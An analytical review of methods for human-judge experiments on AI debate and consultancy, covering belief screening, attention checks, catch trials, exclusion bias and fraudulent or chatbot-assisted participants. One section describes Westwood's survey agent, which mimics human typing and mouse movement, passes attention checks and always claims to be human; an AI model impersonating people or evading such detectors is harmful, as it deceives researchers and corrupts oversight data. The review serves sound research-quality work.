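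Each of the ten topics had a pair of general statements, one true and one false, and ten narrower questions. On supersonic flight, participants first said whether humans have developed supersonic aircraft, which put them in the correct or mistaken group. They then chose between two narrower statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded exploratory research, and rated their confidence. After reading a debate about the narrower question, or questioning a consultant about it, they answered it again. Each person saw only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could learn the format from earlier sessions.

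Some of the topics aren't very obscure, such as planets around other stars and the first images of a black hole, which have both been in the news. Even so, participants answered only 48% of the narrower questions correctly beforehand, and their average confidence was usually between 50 and 65 out of 100. The team had balanced the groups, which kept well-informed people from dominating the sample and makes the low score weaker evidence of ignorance. But the team says the original split was already reasonably even, and the modest confidence also suggests that many people were guessing.

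A belief question sorts people correctly only if its answer key is right. One of the general statements that Carro and colleagues count as true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. A judge thinking of hearts and kidneys ready for transplant could reasonably choose the opposite, and the study would then classify her as mistaken even though she understood the subject well. The researchers acknowledge that no domain experts verified the statements. The sorting worked, but only loosely. Across the human experiments, 67% of judges' first answers to the narrower question matched their general belief, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated.

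| Protocol | General belief | Judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Correct | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | Mistaken | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | Correct | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | Mistaken | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The overall improvement with debate was statistically significant, but the changes within individual belief groups were not after correction for the number of tests. Judges with mistaken beliefs gained 24 points from debate but still scored below the 50% expected from random guessing.

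Judges in the consultancy condition were 49% accurate, so they could not tell an honest adviser from a dishonest one. This result passes the check that the programming pilots failed. The judges' confidence also rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 while their accuracy slipped. Carro and colleagues had anticipated that a model trained to be truthful might argue a false side half-heartedly. To keep it from drifting towards agreement, they required each debater and consultant to argue throughout from the general statement on its side, true or false.

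### Two groups that started ten points apart

Before reading any arguments, judges in the debate group scored 41.3% and those in the consultancy group scored 51.3%. Judges with correct general beliefs scored almost the same in both groups, so the gap comes mainly from judges with mistaken beliefs, who scored 20% in the debate group and 37.5% in the consultancy group. The consultancy group also had fewer mistaken judges, but with as many as the debate group, its starting score would still have been about 49%.

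A gap like this makes gains hard to compare because of regression to the mean. A group that scores unusually low partly through bad luck will tend to score closer to average next time, even if nothing has helped it. If every judge in the debate group had forgotten her first answer and guessed again, the group would have risen to about 50%, a gain of nearly 9 points. That is more than half of the 16 points that debate appeared to add.

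The real effect of luck is probably smaller, because people usually repeat their first answer rather than guess again. The number of judges who changed their answers gives an idea of how much smaller. In the debate group, 19 of the 54 judges who started wrong switched to the right answer, and 4 of the 38 who started right switched to the wrong one. If right and wrong judges had switched at the same rate, the group would have gained about 4 points, so most of its improvement came from wrong judges being more likely to switch than right ones. In the consultancy group, 16 of 39 wrong judges and 18 of 41 right ones switched, as we would expect if the adviser's arguments were equally persuasive in either direction.

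Two other groups read the same kind of debate before a discussion, which was with other people in one experiment and with two language models in the other. These groups began at 52.0% and 50.5%, and gained 11.0 and 3.8 points from the debate itself. The group behind the headline result started lowest and gained most, as expected from regression to the mean. Across all three groups, the 324 judges rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This 10-point gain is a better estimate of debate's effect than the headline 16 points.

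Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not, because the change was significant only in the debate group. This doesn't establish that the two protocols differ, since the same pattern can easily occur when the true effects are similar, particularly when one group is small. The paper's methods describe direct tests between protocols, but the only one reported in the human results compares two versions of debate, and it found no significant difference.

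A rough comparison from the published counts puts final accuracy 8.9 points higher with debate than with consultancy, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +24. The gain in accuracy was 18.8 points larger with debate, with an interval from about 2 to 36, but that difference includes any recovery from a starting accuracy that was low by chance. If both groups had started at 50% and switched answers at the observed rates, debate would have finished about 14 points ahead, with an interval from roughly 0 to 27. Debate was probably better than consultancy in this experiment, but 80 consultancy judges are too few to be sure.

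The protocols may have differed in other respects too. Participants were randomly assigned to narrower questions within each topic, but the paper presents the protocols as separate experiments. Pay averaged £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy, and better-paid judges may have tried harder. A team can avoid this problem by recruiting everyone at once for the same fee, measuring their beliefs, and then randomly assigning people within each belief group to debate or consultancy.

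The second version of debate tested whether judges had learned something general. After reading a debate on one narrow question, they answered a different one on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, which was not significantly better than chance. The higher accuracy on the second question is encouraging, because a judge convinced that supersonic airliners existed should find other questions about them easier, but the two questions may have differed in difficulty.

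### How screening questions affect the judges

Asking judges about a belief can change how they judge, an effect psychologists call priming. A judge who has just said that supersonic aircraft don't exist has that opinion in mind when the debate begins, and may defend it to look consistent. The question can instead alert her that the matter is disputed and make her read more critically. Carro and colleagues asked about both the general and the specific belief immediately before the debate, when priming could have the most effect.

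Asking the same judges before and after made sense because it shows who changed their mind and in which direction. Earlier studies often measured naive accuracy in a separate condition, but the switching figures above required asking the same people twice. The drawback is that every judge commits to an answer in advance, which a real overseer might never do.

A team can measure how asking judges about their initial beliefs affects final accuracy by skipping the question for a random half of them. Reliably detecting a change from 60% to 75% takes about 150 judges in each half, but detecting a change from 60% to 65% takes nearly 1,500. Smaller studies are better off asking about beliefs days earlier, in a separate survey that also includes unrelated questions. This weakens the priming, although some of the people surveyed won't come back.

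People also give false answers to qualify. Ignorance is easier to fake than knowledge, since any programmer can deliberately fail a programming test. A two-choice test offers a partial safeguard. Someone who guesses on 20 questions will get five or fewer right only about 2% of the time, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. This works only on subjects where people have no misconceptions, because a sincerely mistaken person also scores below chance.

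False answers to a screening question cause more trouble when few people hold the opinion being screened for. Suppose 10% of a pool are sceptics, and 5% of the rest say they are, either by mistake or because they have guessed whom the researchers want. Of every 1,000 people surveyed, 100 real sceptics and 45 others will qualify, so nearly a third of the judges recruited as sceptics won't be sceptics.

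Researchers can reduce this share by not advertising which answer qualifies, by accepting people on both sides of the issue, and by asking again in different words a week later. If the false claims are independent mistakes, requiring the same answer twice cuts the 45 false claims to two or three. Asking twice is less effective against people who have worked out what the team wants and remember what they said. It also removes real participants whose opinions are mild or changeable, so the remaining judges will hold firmer views than the average sceptic.

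## Attention checks and catch trials

A judge who passes a reading test and knows nothing about the subject can still click through the debates without reading them. Researchers use attention checks to find such people. The practice is common in psychology. In *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?*, Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues (2025) found that 42% of the 139 articles published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 2019 used checks to exclude participants. But exclusions can damage an experiment, particularly if the check comes after the team has assigned judges to a protocol.

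### How inattentive judges dilute a result

Judges who guess whatever the protocol, like those in the earlier example of an untested pool, shrink the difference between protocols. If they make up a share $c$ of the sample,

$$\text{measured difference} = (1-c)\times\text{real difference}$$

If 15% of judges guess, a real difference of 10 points shows up as 8.5. The number of judges needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the team needs 1/0.85² times as many, or about 38% more. If a check removed every guesser and no one else, the team would have to recruit only 18% more people to replace them.

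The formula holds only if guessing is equally common under both protocols. If attentive judges score 70% under both, but 10% of judges guess in debates and 30% in consultancies, debate will score 68% and consultancy 64%. Debate's lead would then come entirely from keeping more judges attentive. That could be a benefit if the intended overseers are annotators who also get bored, but it doesn't show that debate exposes lies.

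It also assumes that inattentive people answer at random, and many of those who fail checks don't. Lundmark and colleagues analysed 66 runs of survey experiments with 194,433 people, all recruited from opt-in panels between 2015 and 2019. An attention check followed each experiment, and 40% of people failed it. The experimental treatment would have had no effect on them if they had answered at random, but its average effect was 0.02, compared with 0.06 among those who passed and 0.05 in the whole sample.

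Excluding participants who failed the checks made little difference to the conclusions. Of the 66 effects, 57 were statistically significant before the exclusion and 57 after it, with two gaining significance and two losing it. The exclusion also didn't improve the chance of detecting an effect, which depends roughly on the effect's size multiplied by the square root of the sample size. The effect size was 0.05 among all participants and 0.06 among those who passed, but removing 40% of the sample multiplied the square root by 0.77, and 0.06 × 0.77 is about 0.046, slightly less than 0.05.

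### What each kind of check detects

| Check | Example | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed-response item | "Please select 'Slightly disagree' below" | People who answer without reading the question | People who read single lines but skim long arguments |
| Comprehension question | "How often does the adviser argue for the wrong answer?" | People who misunderstood the rules | People who understood the rules and later stopped trying |
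| Timing rule | At least two minutes per question | People who can't have read the text | People who leave the page open and do something else |
| Catch trial | A debate in which one argument belongs to a different question | People who don't read the arguments | People who notice an irrelevant argument but don't weigh relevant ones |

Instructed-response items are the easiest to write. *Using Instructed Response Items as Attention Checks in Web Surveys* found that they identify people who also give the same answer to item after item, rush, skip questions and contradict themselves. Some versions hide the instruction. In one that Lundmark and colleagues studied, a paragraph about leisure activities ends by telling readers to ignore the list, tick only the last box and write that they have read the instructions. When the instruction was in plain view, people who passed the check responded more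 strongly to the experimental treatment than people who failed it, but there was no such difference when the instruction was hidden.

A single attention check is a weak filter. Gordon and Cozzolino (2024), in *Checking the Checkers*, found that every type of check they examined was related to measured attention, but that the type researchers use most was very poor at separating attentive from inattentive people. In Morning Consult's *Using effective attention checks in surveys*, the treatment effect among people who passed one check was usually still slightly smaller than the polling firm expected from earlier studies, presumably because some inattentive people had passed too. These checks are even weaker against AI agents, which can easily follow written instructions.

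Comprehension questions, such as those Recchia and colleagues asked about the instructions, test understanding as well as attention, so a wrong answer may mean that the instructions were unclear. Researchers can also ask what happened in the experiment itself, which psychologists call a manipulation check. Among the types of check that Lundmark and colleagues compared, manipulation checks produced the largest gap in treatment effects between people who passed and people who failed. This doesn't prove that they measure attention best, because people are more likely both to remember a treatment and to show its effect if it made an impression on them.

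Timing rules need no extra questions, but time is a poor guide to quality. Parrish and colleagues found no correlation between a judge's average time and average accuracy in their single-turn debate study, where judges typically used about a minute of their 90 seconds. A fixed minimum time is also easier to meet in a debate than in a consultancy with half as much text. Liu and colleagues' limit of 400 words a minute adjusts for length, but still penalises very fast readers. Rettig and Blom (2024) warn that removing inattentive people is likely to leave a biased sample, and recommend shortening questions so that people of different abilities will read them.

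### The catch trials of Parrish and colleagues

Catch trials look just like the real task. Parrish and colleagues made about 10% of their tasks catch trials. In the conditions with quotations or arguments, they paired the wrong answer with a quotation or argument from another question about the same story. Anyone who read both sides should have noticed that one had nothing to do with the question. Judges who saw only the story had no quotations or arguments to compare, so the team gave them questions they could answer within a minute by skimming or by searching for a quoted phrase.

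The pay alone gave judges little reason not to guess. They earned 15 cents per task plus 40 cents for a right answer. The team set the base pay low to discourage guessing, but a judge with 65% accuracy would average 41 cents per task, while one who guessed at random would average 35 cents and could finish in a few seconds.

The team tracked catch-trial accuracy separately in each condition. Once a judge had completed at least five catch trials in a condition, an accuracy below 60% barred that person from further tasks. At exactly five trials, this means two or fewer right answers. If a judge gets each catch trial right with probability $p$, the chance of being barred is

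$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{5}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

Median accuracy on the catch trials was 88.9% among people who had done at least five. A judge with that accuracy has about a 1% chance of being barred at the fifth trial, compared with 50% for someone who answers by flipping a coin.

More trials separate the two better, but the result depends on whether the team applies the rule once or after every trial.

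| Catch trials completed | Coin-flippers who survive, rule applied once | Coin-flippers who survive, rule applied after every trial from the fifth | Judges with 88.9% accuracy barred, rule applied once | Judges with 88.9% accuracy barred, rule applied after every trial from the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 38% | 19% | 0.3% | 4% |
| 20 | 25% | 8% | 0.01% | 4% |

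Parrish and colleagues monitored accuracy continuously, so the columns for repeated checking describe their rule better. Repeated checking catches far more participants who guess at random, but it also bars good judges who have an unlucky start. Nearly all of the risk to good judges falls between the fifth and seventh trials, since even four right out of seven is below 60%.

When few judges are guessing, a large share of the judges the rule excludes are good ones. Suppose 5% of judges flip coins and the rest have 88.9% accuracy. By the tenth catch trial, the rule will have barred about 7% of all judges, and nearly half of those barred will be good judges. The team could avoid most of these errors by waiting until the tenth catch trial to apply the rule. But with one catch trial in every ten tasks, a coin-flipper would have judged about 90 real questions by then.

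The rule barred 6.2% of workers, or about 12 of the 194. Parrish and colleagues took this low rate and the high median as signs that most people made an honest effort. The median is good evidence for the people it covers, but the 6.2% is weaker evidence because a judge had to complete about 50 tasks in one condition before the rule could apply, and only 102 of the 194 completed even ten in every condition. Someone who guessed on 30 questions and left would probably never have triggered the rule.

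The team also argued that combining three judges' answers to each question limits the damage, but it does so only partly. If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. Replacing one of them with a judge who answers by coin flip lowers that to 70%, the same as a single good judge. If few judges answered this way, though, most questions would have had none of them.

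Judges can fail a catch trial for reasons other than inattention. The team counted unanswered tasks as wrong, so a slow reader could lose points by running out of time. In the story-only condition, a careful judge who didn't think to use the browser's search function was at a disadvantage. A judge would score 88.9% on two-choice trials by solving 78% of them and guessing the rest, and time pressure could have caused some of those guesses.

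### Attentive people who fail

Some people understand an attention check but refuse to comply. *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions* (2022) found that 61% of the people who failed an instructed-response item seemed to have done so deliberately. Most respondents understood why researchers use checks, but a sizeable minority found them controlling or annoying. More people passed when the survey gave an understandable reason for the check, which a researcher can do in one sentence.

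Curran (2019) notes that researchers can't tell from a failed item whether a participant was inattentive, overthinking or briefly rebellious, so they may be discarding thoughtful people. These people could be valuable in an oversight experiment because someone who resists a pointless instruction may also resist a persuasive liar, although the surveys above didn't test that.

Checks could also make the remaining judges more deliberate. Kung, Kwok and Brown tested this with 816 people in *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?* and found no evidence that checks altered answers to a well-established management questionnaire. Catch trials in a debate could also teach judges who have seen several irrelevant arguments to look for irrelevance instead of weighing evidence. The immediate feedback in the single-turn study would have made this shortcut easier to learn.

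### Why late exclusions can bias the comparison

Random assignment makes the judges in two protocols alike on average, including in ways nobody has measured. Excluding judges who later fail a check can undo this if the protocol affects who fails.

Suppose debate and consultancy are equally good. A team assigns 100 judges to each. In each group, 50 careful judges score 80% and 50 casual judges score 60%. After the session, the team asks everyone a question about what they read. The debate transcripts are longer, so 40 of the 50 casual judges in the debate group fail the question, compared with 10 of 50 in the consultancy group. All the careful judges pass.

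| Group | Careful judges | Casual judges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, everyone | 50 | 50 | 70% |
| Consultancy, everyone | 50 | 50 | 70% |
| Debate, after exclusions | 50 | 10 | 76.7% |
| Consultancy, after exclusions | 50 | 40 | 71.1% |

Debate now appears to be nearly 6 points better, and a larger sample would only make the team more confident in the false result.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that this bias can be any size and in either direction. Dropping participants can cause it, and so can statistically controlling for something measured after the treatment. The three researchers found one or both practices in 35 of the 75 experimental articles they reviewed from three leading political science journals.

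They also produced the bias on purpose. They told half of 1,234 people on MTurk that Donald Trump had named a state judge, Allison Eid, as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This news lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 on a four-point scale. They then looked only at people who placed themselves close to her politically, using a question asked after the news. In this group, the news seemed to raise support by 0.26. It had made her look more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after hearing it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without hearing it.

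Equal failure rates don't rule out the problem, because different people may fail under each protocol. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) prove this in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* with an extreme example, adapted here to judges. A third of judges are always right but pass the check only in debate. Another third are always wrong and pass only in consultancy. The rest are always wrong and pass in both. Under each protocol, two thirds of judges pass and true accuracy is one third. After excluding the judges who fail, measured accuracy is 50% in debate and zero in consultancy.

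Something similar, though milder, happened when Aronow and colleagues repeated a survey experiment about nuclear weapons with 2,733 people. Failure rates under two versions of the news story were almost the same, at 6.4% and 7.5%, but women made up 25% of those who failed under one version and 64% under the other. In this case, the original study's conclusion became stronger when the researchers kept the people who failed.

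Statistical adjustment can help if the team knows what kind of person fails attention checks. *On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* recommends controlling for anything that affects both attentiveness and the outcome. In the invented example, the false difference disappears when careful and casual judges are compared only with others of the same type. A team could control for a reading score from the qualification test, but a single score is unlikely to capture every relevant difference between people.

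The danger also depends on how many people the team drops. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, recruited people on Prolific to play students planning their courses with a human adviser. The adviser either made a mistake or didn't, and worked alone, with an AI tool used on request, or with an AI that checked the plan automatically. The attention checks were inside the simulation and the final questionnaire, so participants took them after being randomly assigned to one of the six versions. The team dropped three of the 160 participants for failing the checks, which left 157.

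Excluding three people can't have changed the result much. The main finding was that people had less trust in an adviser who had made a mistake, even though every schedule ended up correct. Each group in that comparison had roughly 80 people. Even if all three exclusions came from the same group, and each person's rating was 6 points from that group's average on the seven-point scale, the average would shift by less than a quarter of a point. If 40% had failed, as in Lundmark and colleagues' data, excluding them could have produced or hidden an effect of almost any size.

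### A defensible rule

Checks are safest before participants are assigned to a protocol, because the protocol can't then influence who fails. Aronow and colleagues note that early exclusions narrow the population to attentive people but leave the comparison between treatments unbiased. Kane, Velez and Barabas (2023), in *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias*, propose a version that suits oversight experiments well. Everyone reads the same short passage before the experiment and answers factual questions about it, so the treatment can't affect the measure of attention.

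For judges, the passage could be a short practice debate, followed by four questions with four options each. If passing requires at least three correct answers, about 5% of people who guess would pass, compared with 99% of people who answer each question correctly 95% of the time. The team would then randomly assign only those who pass to experimental conditions. It could also explain why it is asking the questions, and let people who fail reread the debate and try a new set, although a second attempt would let a few more guessers pass.

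The team should fix the cutoff before it sees any results and publish it with the study plan. The plan needs to include the number of questions, the pass mark, any time limit, and how the team will handle answers from people who fail partway through. A team that chooses among several reasonable cutoffs after seeing the results can unintentionally pick the one that makes its protocol look best.

An early check can't detect boredom in the second hour, so long studies still need catch trials. These should be equally hard under every protocol, which is difficult when one protocol shows two arguments and another shows one. The team can use the scores to estimate how much judges' attention drifted and to decide whom to invite back, but it should keep everyone in the main analysis. If the team has to stop someone partway through, it should still count the answers that person already gave.

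A paper should report results for everyone assigned to a protocol, and again without the people who failed the checks. The first result measures the protocol's effect on all the judges, including any dilution from inattention. If debate leads by 8 points among everyone and by 10 among those who passed, dilution could explain the difference. If debate leads only after exclusions, and more people failed in one protocol than in the other, the exclusions may have created the lead.

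## Fraud, bots and judges who consult a language model

A judge who pastes every debate into a chatbot can pass the attention checks, answer the comprehension questions and submit a well-written explanation of the verdict. These checks and explanations therefore don't show whether the verdict was the judge's own or whether the judge is a person.

### Four problems that people call "bots"

Scripted bots are simple programs that fill in forms, often at random. AI agents are language models that control a web browser and can read and complete a study without human help. Some people take part under a false identity or run several accounts to get paid more than once. Others use their real identity but ask a language model for the answers.

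| Problem | Likely score on two-choice questions | Damage to an oversight experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted bots | About 50% | Differences between protocols shrink |
| AI agents | The agent's own accuracy | A model replaces the human judge |
| False identities, several accounts | An ordinary person's accuracy | The sample is the wrong population, with fewer independent judges than it seems |
| Real participants who ask a model | Close to the model's accuracy | The capability gap disappears, and the judge looks excellent |

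A few people with several accounts each can make a study's results much less precise. Suppose a study has 200 judge accounts, but ten people control five accounts each. If each of them gives the same answers on every account, the results are only as precise as those from 100 independent judges. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on MTurk and Prolific. They found that 40.8% of participants on MTurk and none on Prolific had closely related internet addresses, which may indicate that participants were working together.

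### Why consulting a model does the most harm

A judge who consults a second AI closes the capability gap that an oversight experiment depends on. Leading models already outscore human experts on GPQA Diamond, so a judge recruited for knowing no chemistry can get expert-level chemistry advice in another browser tab. If that advice leads to a correct verdict, the team will mistakenly credit the protocol.

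If a human judge pastes the whole debate into a language model and asks which side is right, the experiment tests the model as judge instead of the human. Carro and colleagues showed in experiments that human and language-model judges are not interchangeable.

Suppose that a share $c$ of the judges copy the answer of a chatbot with accuracy $m$, while the others reach an accuracy of $a$. The measured accuracy is

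$$(1-c)\,a + c\,m$$

Bots and careless participants pull the judges' measured accuracy towards 50%, a poor result that gives the team a reason to investigate. Participants who consult a chatbot raise measured accuracy whenever the chatbot is better than the judges, and few teams investigate a good result.

Judges who consult a chatbot can also create a false difference between protocols. Suppose unaided judges score 65% under both debate and consultancy, and the chatbot scores 85%. Suppose also that debate transcripts are longer, so 25% of judges give them to the chatbot, compared with 5% in consultancy. Debate will then score 70% and consultancy 66%, although the two are equally good. Chatbot use can also inflate naive accuracy, because judges who get no help from the experiment have the most reason to look for it elsewhere. If 20% of them use the chatbot, a true baseline of 55% rises to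 61%, and any protocol appears to add 6 points less than it does.

The evidence mostly suggests that participants score higher when they consult a language model. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed keystrokes from 928 people in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted text they had not typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. These participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, but their questionnaire answers were less consistent and they were more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant. In the paper's simulations, this much undetected cheating shrank effects by 10% and raised the required sample size by up to 30%.

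Xu and Malkin found the opposite. Only 67.4% of the people they suspected of using a language model passed a comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of the others, although three current chatbots all answered it correctly. They think the suspects may have used a model for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. The gap may also reflect where participants were recruited. Based on the published percentages, about 41 of the 46 suspects came from MTurk, which has long had careless participants, while about 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific. The comparison is therefore largely between two platforms, and is weak evidence of how a chatbot affects a careful judge's accuracy.

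Bonuses for right answers can make the problem worse. Researchers offer them to discourage guessing, but this rewards judges for asking a chatbot too. Judges can also easily have a chatbot write their explanations. Khan and colleagues removed judges whose explanations were poor, a rule that would now favour judges who do this.

### How many participants ask a model

In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) asked Prolific users whether they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions, and 34% said they had. According to Stanford's business school, about 800 people took part, and the researchers promised them that admitting it would not affect their eligibility for future studies. Forty percent had taken at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours.

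That 34% is the share of people who have ever done this, so it doesn't mean that a third of the answers in a typical study come from a model. It may also be too low, because some people won't admit to breaking a platform's rules even when promised immunity. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* notes that MTurk and Prolific both prohibit participants from using AI to complete studies.

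Xu and Malkin looked at participants' behaviour instead. They flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words of outside text, who pasted something into every open-ended question, or who admitted using a model. These rules flagged 8% of participants in the basic survey on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk, though each group had only about 50 people. None of the 150 Prolific participants admitted using a model, including the five whom the other rules flagged. The researchers could not measure how often their rules were wrong because they did not know who had really used a model.

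*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, "evidently LLM-mediated responses" in up to 45% of submissions, which should be treated with caution. In the paper's account of the pilot study, 45% is the share of participants who copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Some of their answers plainly came from a model, but other participants may have copied a phrase or moved their own text around. In Xu and Malkin's data, 30.7% of people copied or pasted at least once, and the researchers did not consider a single instance suspicious.

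Rilla and colleagues also describe a side effect they call spillover, in which people who expect AI to be involved behave differently even when it isn't. For example, a judge who suspects the human debaters are using chatbots may trust them less. Stricter warnings about AI can strengthen that suspicion.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, nine of whom said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had seen signs of language-model use, and the most experienced researchers reported it more often than those with one or two years' experience. Unusually fast completion was one of the two most common signs, but the participants Xu and Malkin suspected took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six. That difference was not statistically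 significant and may also reflect the platforms. Still, a minimum completion time will miss anyone who spends time moving text between windows.

### Westwood's synthetic respondent

An AI agent can complete a survey on its own once someone starts it. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one to test whether it could pass the usual quality checks. The agent has two parts. One extracts the questions and answer options from each page, transcribes any audio, and has a model describe the pictures. It also enters the answers, pausing as if to read, moving the mouse, and making and correcting typing mistakes. The other part, a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini in the main tests), decides what to answer.

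Before each survey, the program draws an age, sex, race, education level, income and home state at random, weighted by census estimates. The model receives this persona and a record of its earlier answers, to keep its answers consistent. A single prompt of about 500 words contains instructions to act like such a person but no guidance on specific questions.

Westwood gave the agent 20 attention-check questions 300 times each. The agent made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. Other tasks were meant to expose a machine because they are too hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The agent declined 97.7% of these. When told to type 17 if it was human and the first five digits of pi if it was a language model, it always typed 17.

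The imitation was imperfect, as the agent named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for ordinary respondents. But its accuracy did vary with the persona's education, from 30.0% without a high-school diploma to 95.5% with a postgraduate degree. In an oversight experiment, such an agent could be hard to distinguish from a human judge with the limited knowledge the experiment requires. The agent could also usually infer the purpose of a study. The purpose of a debate experiment is fairly obvious, so an agent that gives the answers researchers seem to want could help to confirm their hypothesis.

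Agents without this preparation are less convincing. In tests at Prolific, five agents passed 68% of classic attention checks, while people passed 86% (Gordon 2026, *Authenticity checks*). Xu and Malkin tried three commercial browser agents in February 2026. Gemini refused all 90 requests to fill in the survey. Claude refused all 30 when the instructions were to answer without AI, and Perplexity completed seven of 30. Asking the agents to avoid detection made them refuse more often. Anyone who writes their own agent can avoid these refusals, as Westwood did, but a participant who wants to earn a dollar quickly may not bother.

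Westwood's results show that an agent can pass the checks within a survey, but not how many agents take part in real studies or how long one could keep an account. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent would also have to build a credible history on a platform that compares its devices and behaviour across studies. They complain that others can't check Westwood's claims because he has not released his code. PNAS, which published his paper, rejected their reply. Gordon co-wrote the reply, and another co-author used to advise Prolific.

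### What Prolific's detector found

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preprint funded by Prolific, looked for AI agents in real samples. Retraction Watch reported that Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. The preprint's abstract counts samples rather than companies, and gives a range of 11% to 16% for MTurk.

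To test the detector, Prolific ran ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and its own agent through a survey 25 times each. It caught all 125 runs and flagged none of 124 people. This is a good result, but it came from the company that sells the detector and employs two of the preprint's authors. Westwood, who declined an invitation to work on the study, objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome and has not made the tool available to outside researchers, so nobody else can verify the result. Prolific does offer the check to customers for studies built in Qualtrics, but they see only its results, not how it produces them. This complaint is similar to the one about Westwood's code, and both are fair.

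The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. Three chatbots that Gordon's team ran on the survey did far better, so he concludes that most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots. He is probably right, but capable agents could still have produced some of the unflagged responses, since an agent good enough to avoid detection would also give good answers.

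*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher figures. Across seven online platforms, 6% to 41% of participants failed tests that separated verified humans from three AI agents, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. But people are likely to take more care with a researcher in the room than at home, so some online failures may reflect carelessness. The online rates are best read as the share of responses that deserve a closer look. Both preprints found large differences between platforms, and neither comes close to showing that agents dominate every platform.

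### What a perfect test can and can't establish

A detector that makes no mistakes on 124 people may still make mistakes on the next thousand. If its true false-alarm rate were 2.4%, the chance of no false alarms in 124 people would be $0.976^{124}$, or about 5%. The test therefore rules out rates much above 2.4%, but not rates below it.

Small false-alarm rates matter when agents are rare. If $p$ is the share of agents, $s$ the share of them that the detector catches, and $\alpha$ the share of humans it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged responses that really come from agents is

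$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + \alpha\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose 1% of 10,000 responses come from agents. A detector that catches all 100 of them but has a false-alarm rate of 2.4% would also flag about 238 responses from people, so about three in ten flagged responses would come from agents. Readers can do the same calculation with Gordon's figures for other methods.

| Method | Agents caught | Humans wrongly flagged | Flags that are right if 1% are agents |
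|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific's check | 100% | 0% observed, up to 2.4% plausible | 30% to 100% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% | 19% |
| Qualtrics' reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% | 12% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% | 3% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% | 2% |
| Paired questions that test consistency | 30% | 15% | 2% |
| Questions that people shouldn't be able to answer | 47% | 31% | 2% |

The people in this test had the highest approval ratings on Prolific. A wider sample would include more people with unusual devices, browser extensions or accessibility software, so it could produce more false alarms.

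Outside MTurk, the detector flagged fewer than 1% of responses, so its false-alarm rate there can't have been much above 1%. With 1% agents and a 2.4% false-alarm rate, it would have flagged about 3.4%. The low count is therefore credible, even though a good share of the few responses flagged may have come from humans. False alarms matter much less on MTurk. In a sample with 16% flagged, nearly nine in ten flags would be right even at a 2.4% false-alarm rate.

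Missed agents are a bigger uncertainty. If the detector flags 1% but catches only half of the agents, the true share is 2%, and if it catches one in ten, the share is 10%. The 125 test runs came from only five agents, and only Prolific's own was designed to escape detection. Twenty-five successes against that agent are weak evidence that the detector would catch one built by somebody else who had studied it. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the evidence, concludes that nobody has independently validated the platforms' countermeasures against determined opponents.

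### Where the alarming fraud estimates come from

NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a literature review from a research organisation at the University of Chicago, gives fraud rates of 15% to 30% across market research and up to 45% on some platforms. It cites three sources for these figures: the *BMJ Open Quality* article "It's raining bots", a blog post by the market-research company Lab42, and a 2022 work by McCarthy. The review doesn't say which source supplied which figure, or how each source defined and counted fraud.

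Other large estimates also come from companies in the data-quality business. Westwood cites Research Defender's estimate that 31% of raw responses, before cleaning, are fraudulent, and notes that the fraud isn't specifically due to AI. CloudResearch, which sells tools for removing bad data, reports in a set of slides that 18% to 32% of people on three unnamed platforms were "problematic or fraudulent", a category that can include careless participants as well as fraudulent ones. The slides also repeat a figure of about 40% from Case4Quality.

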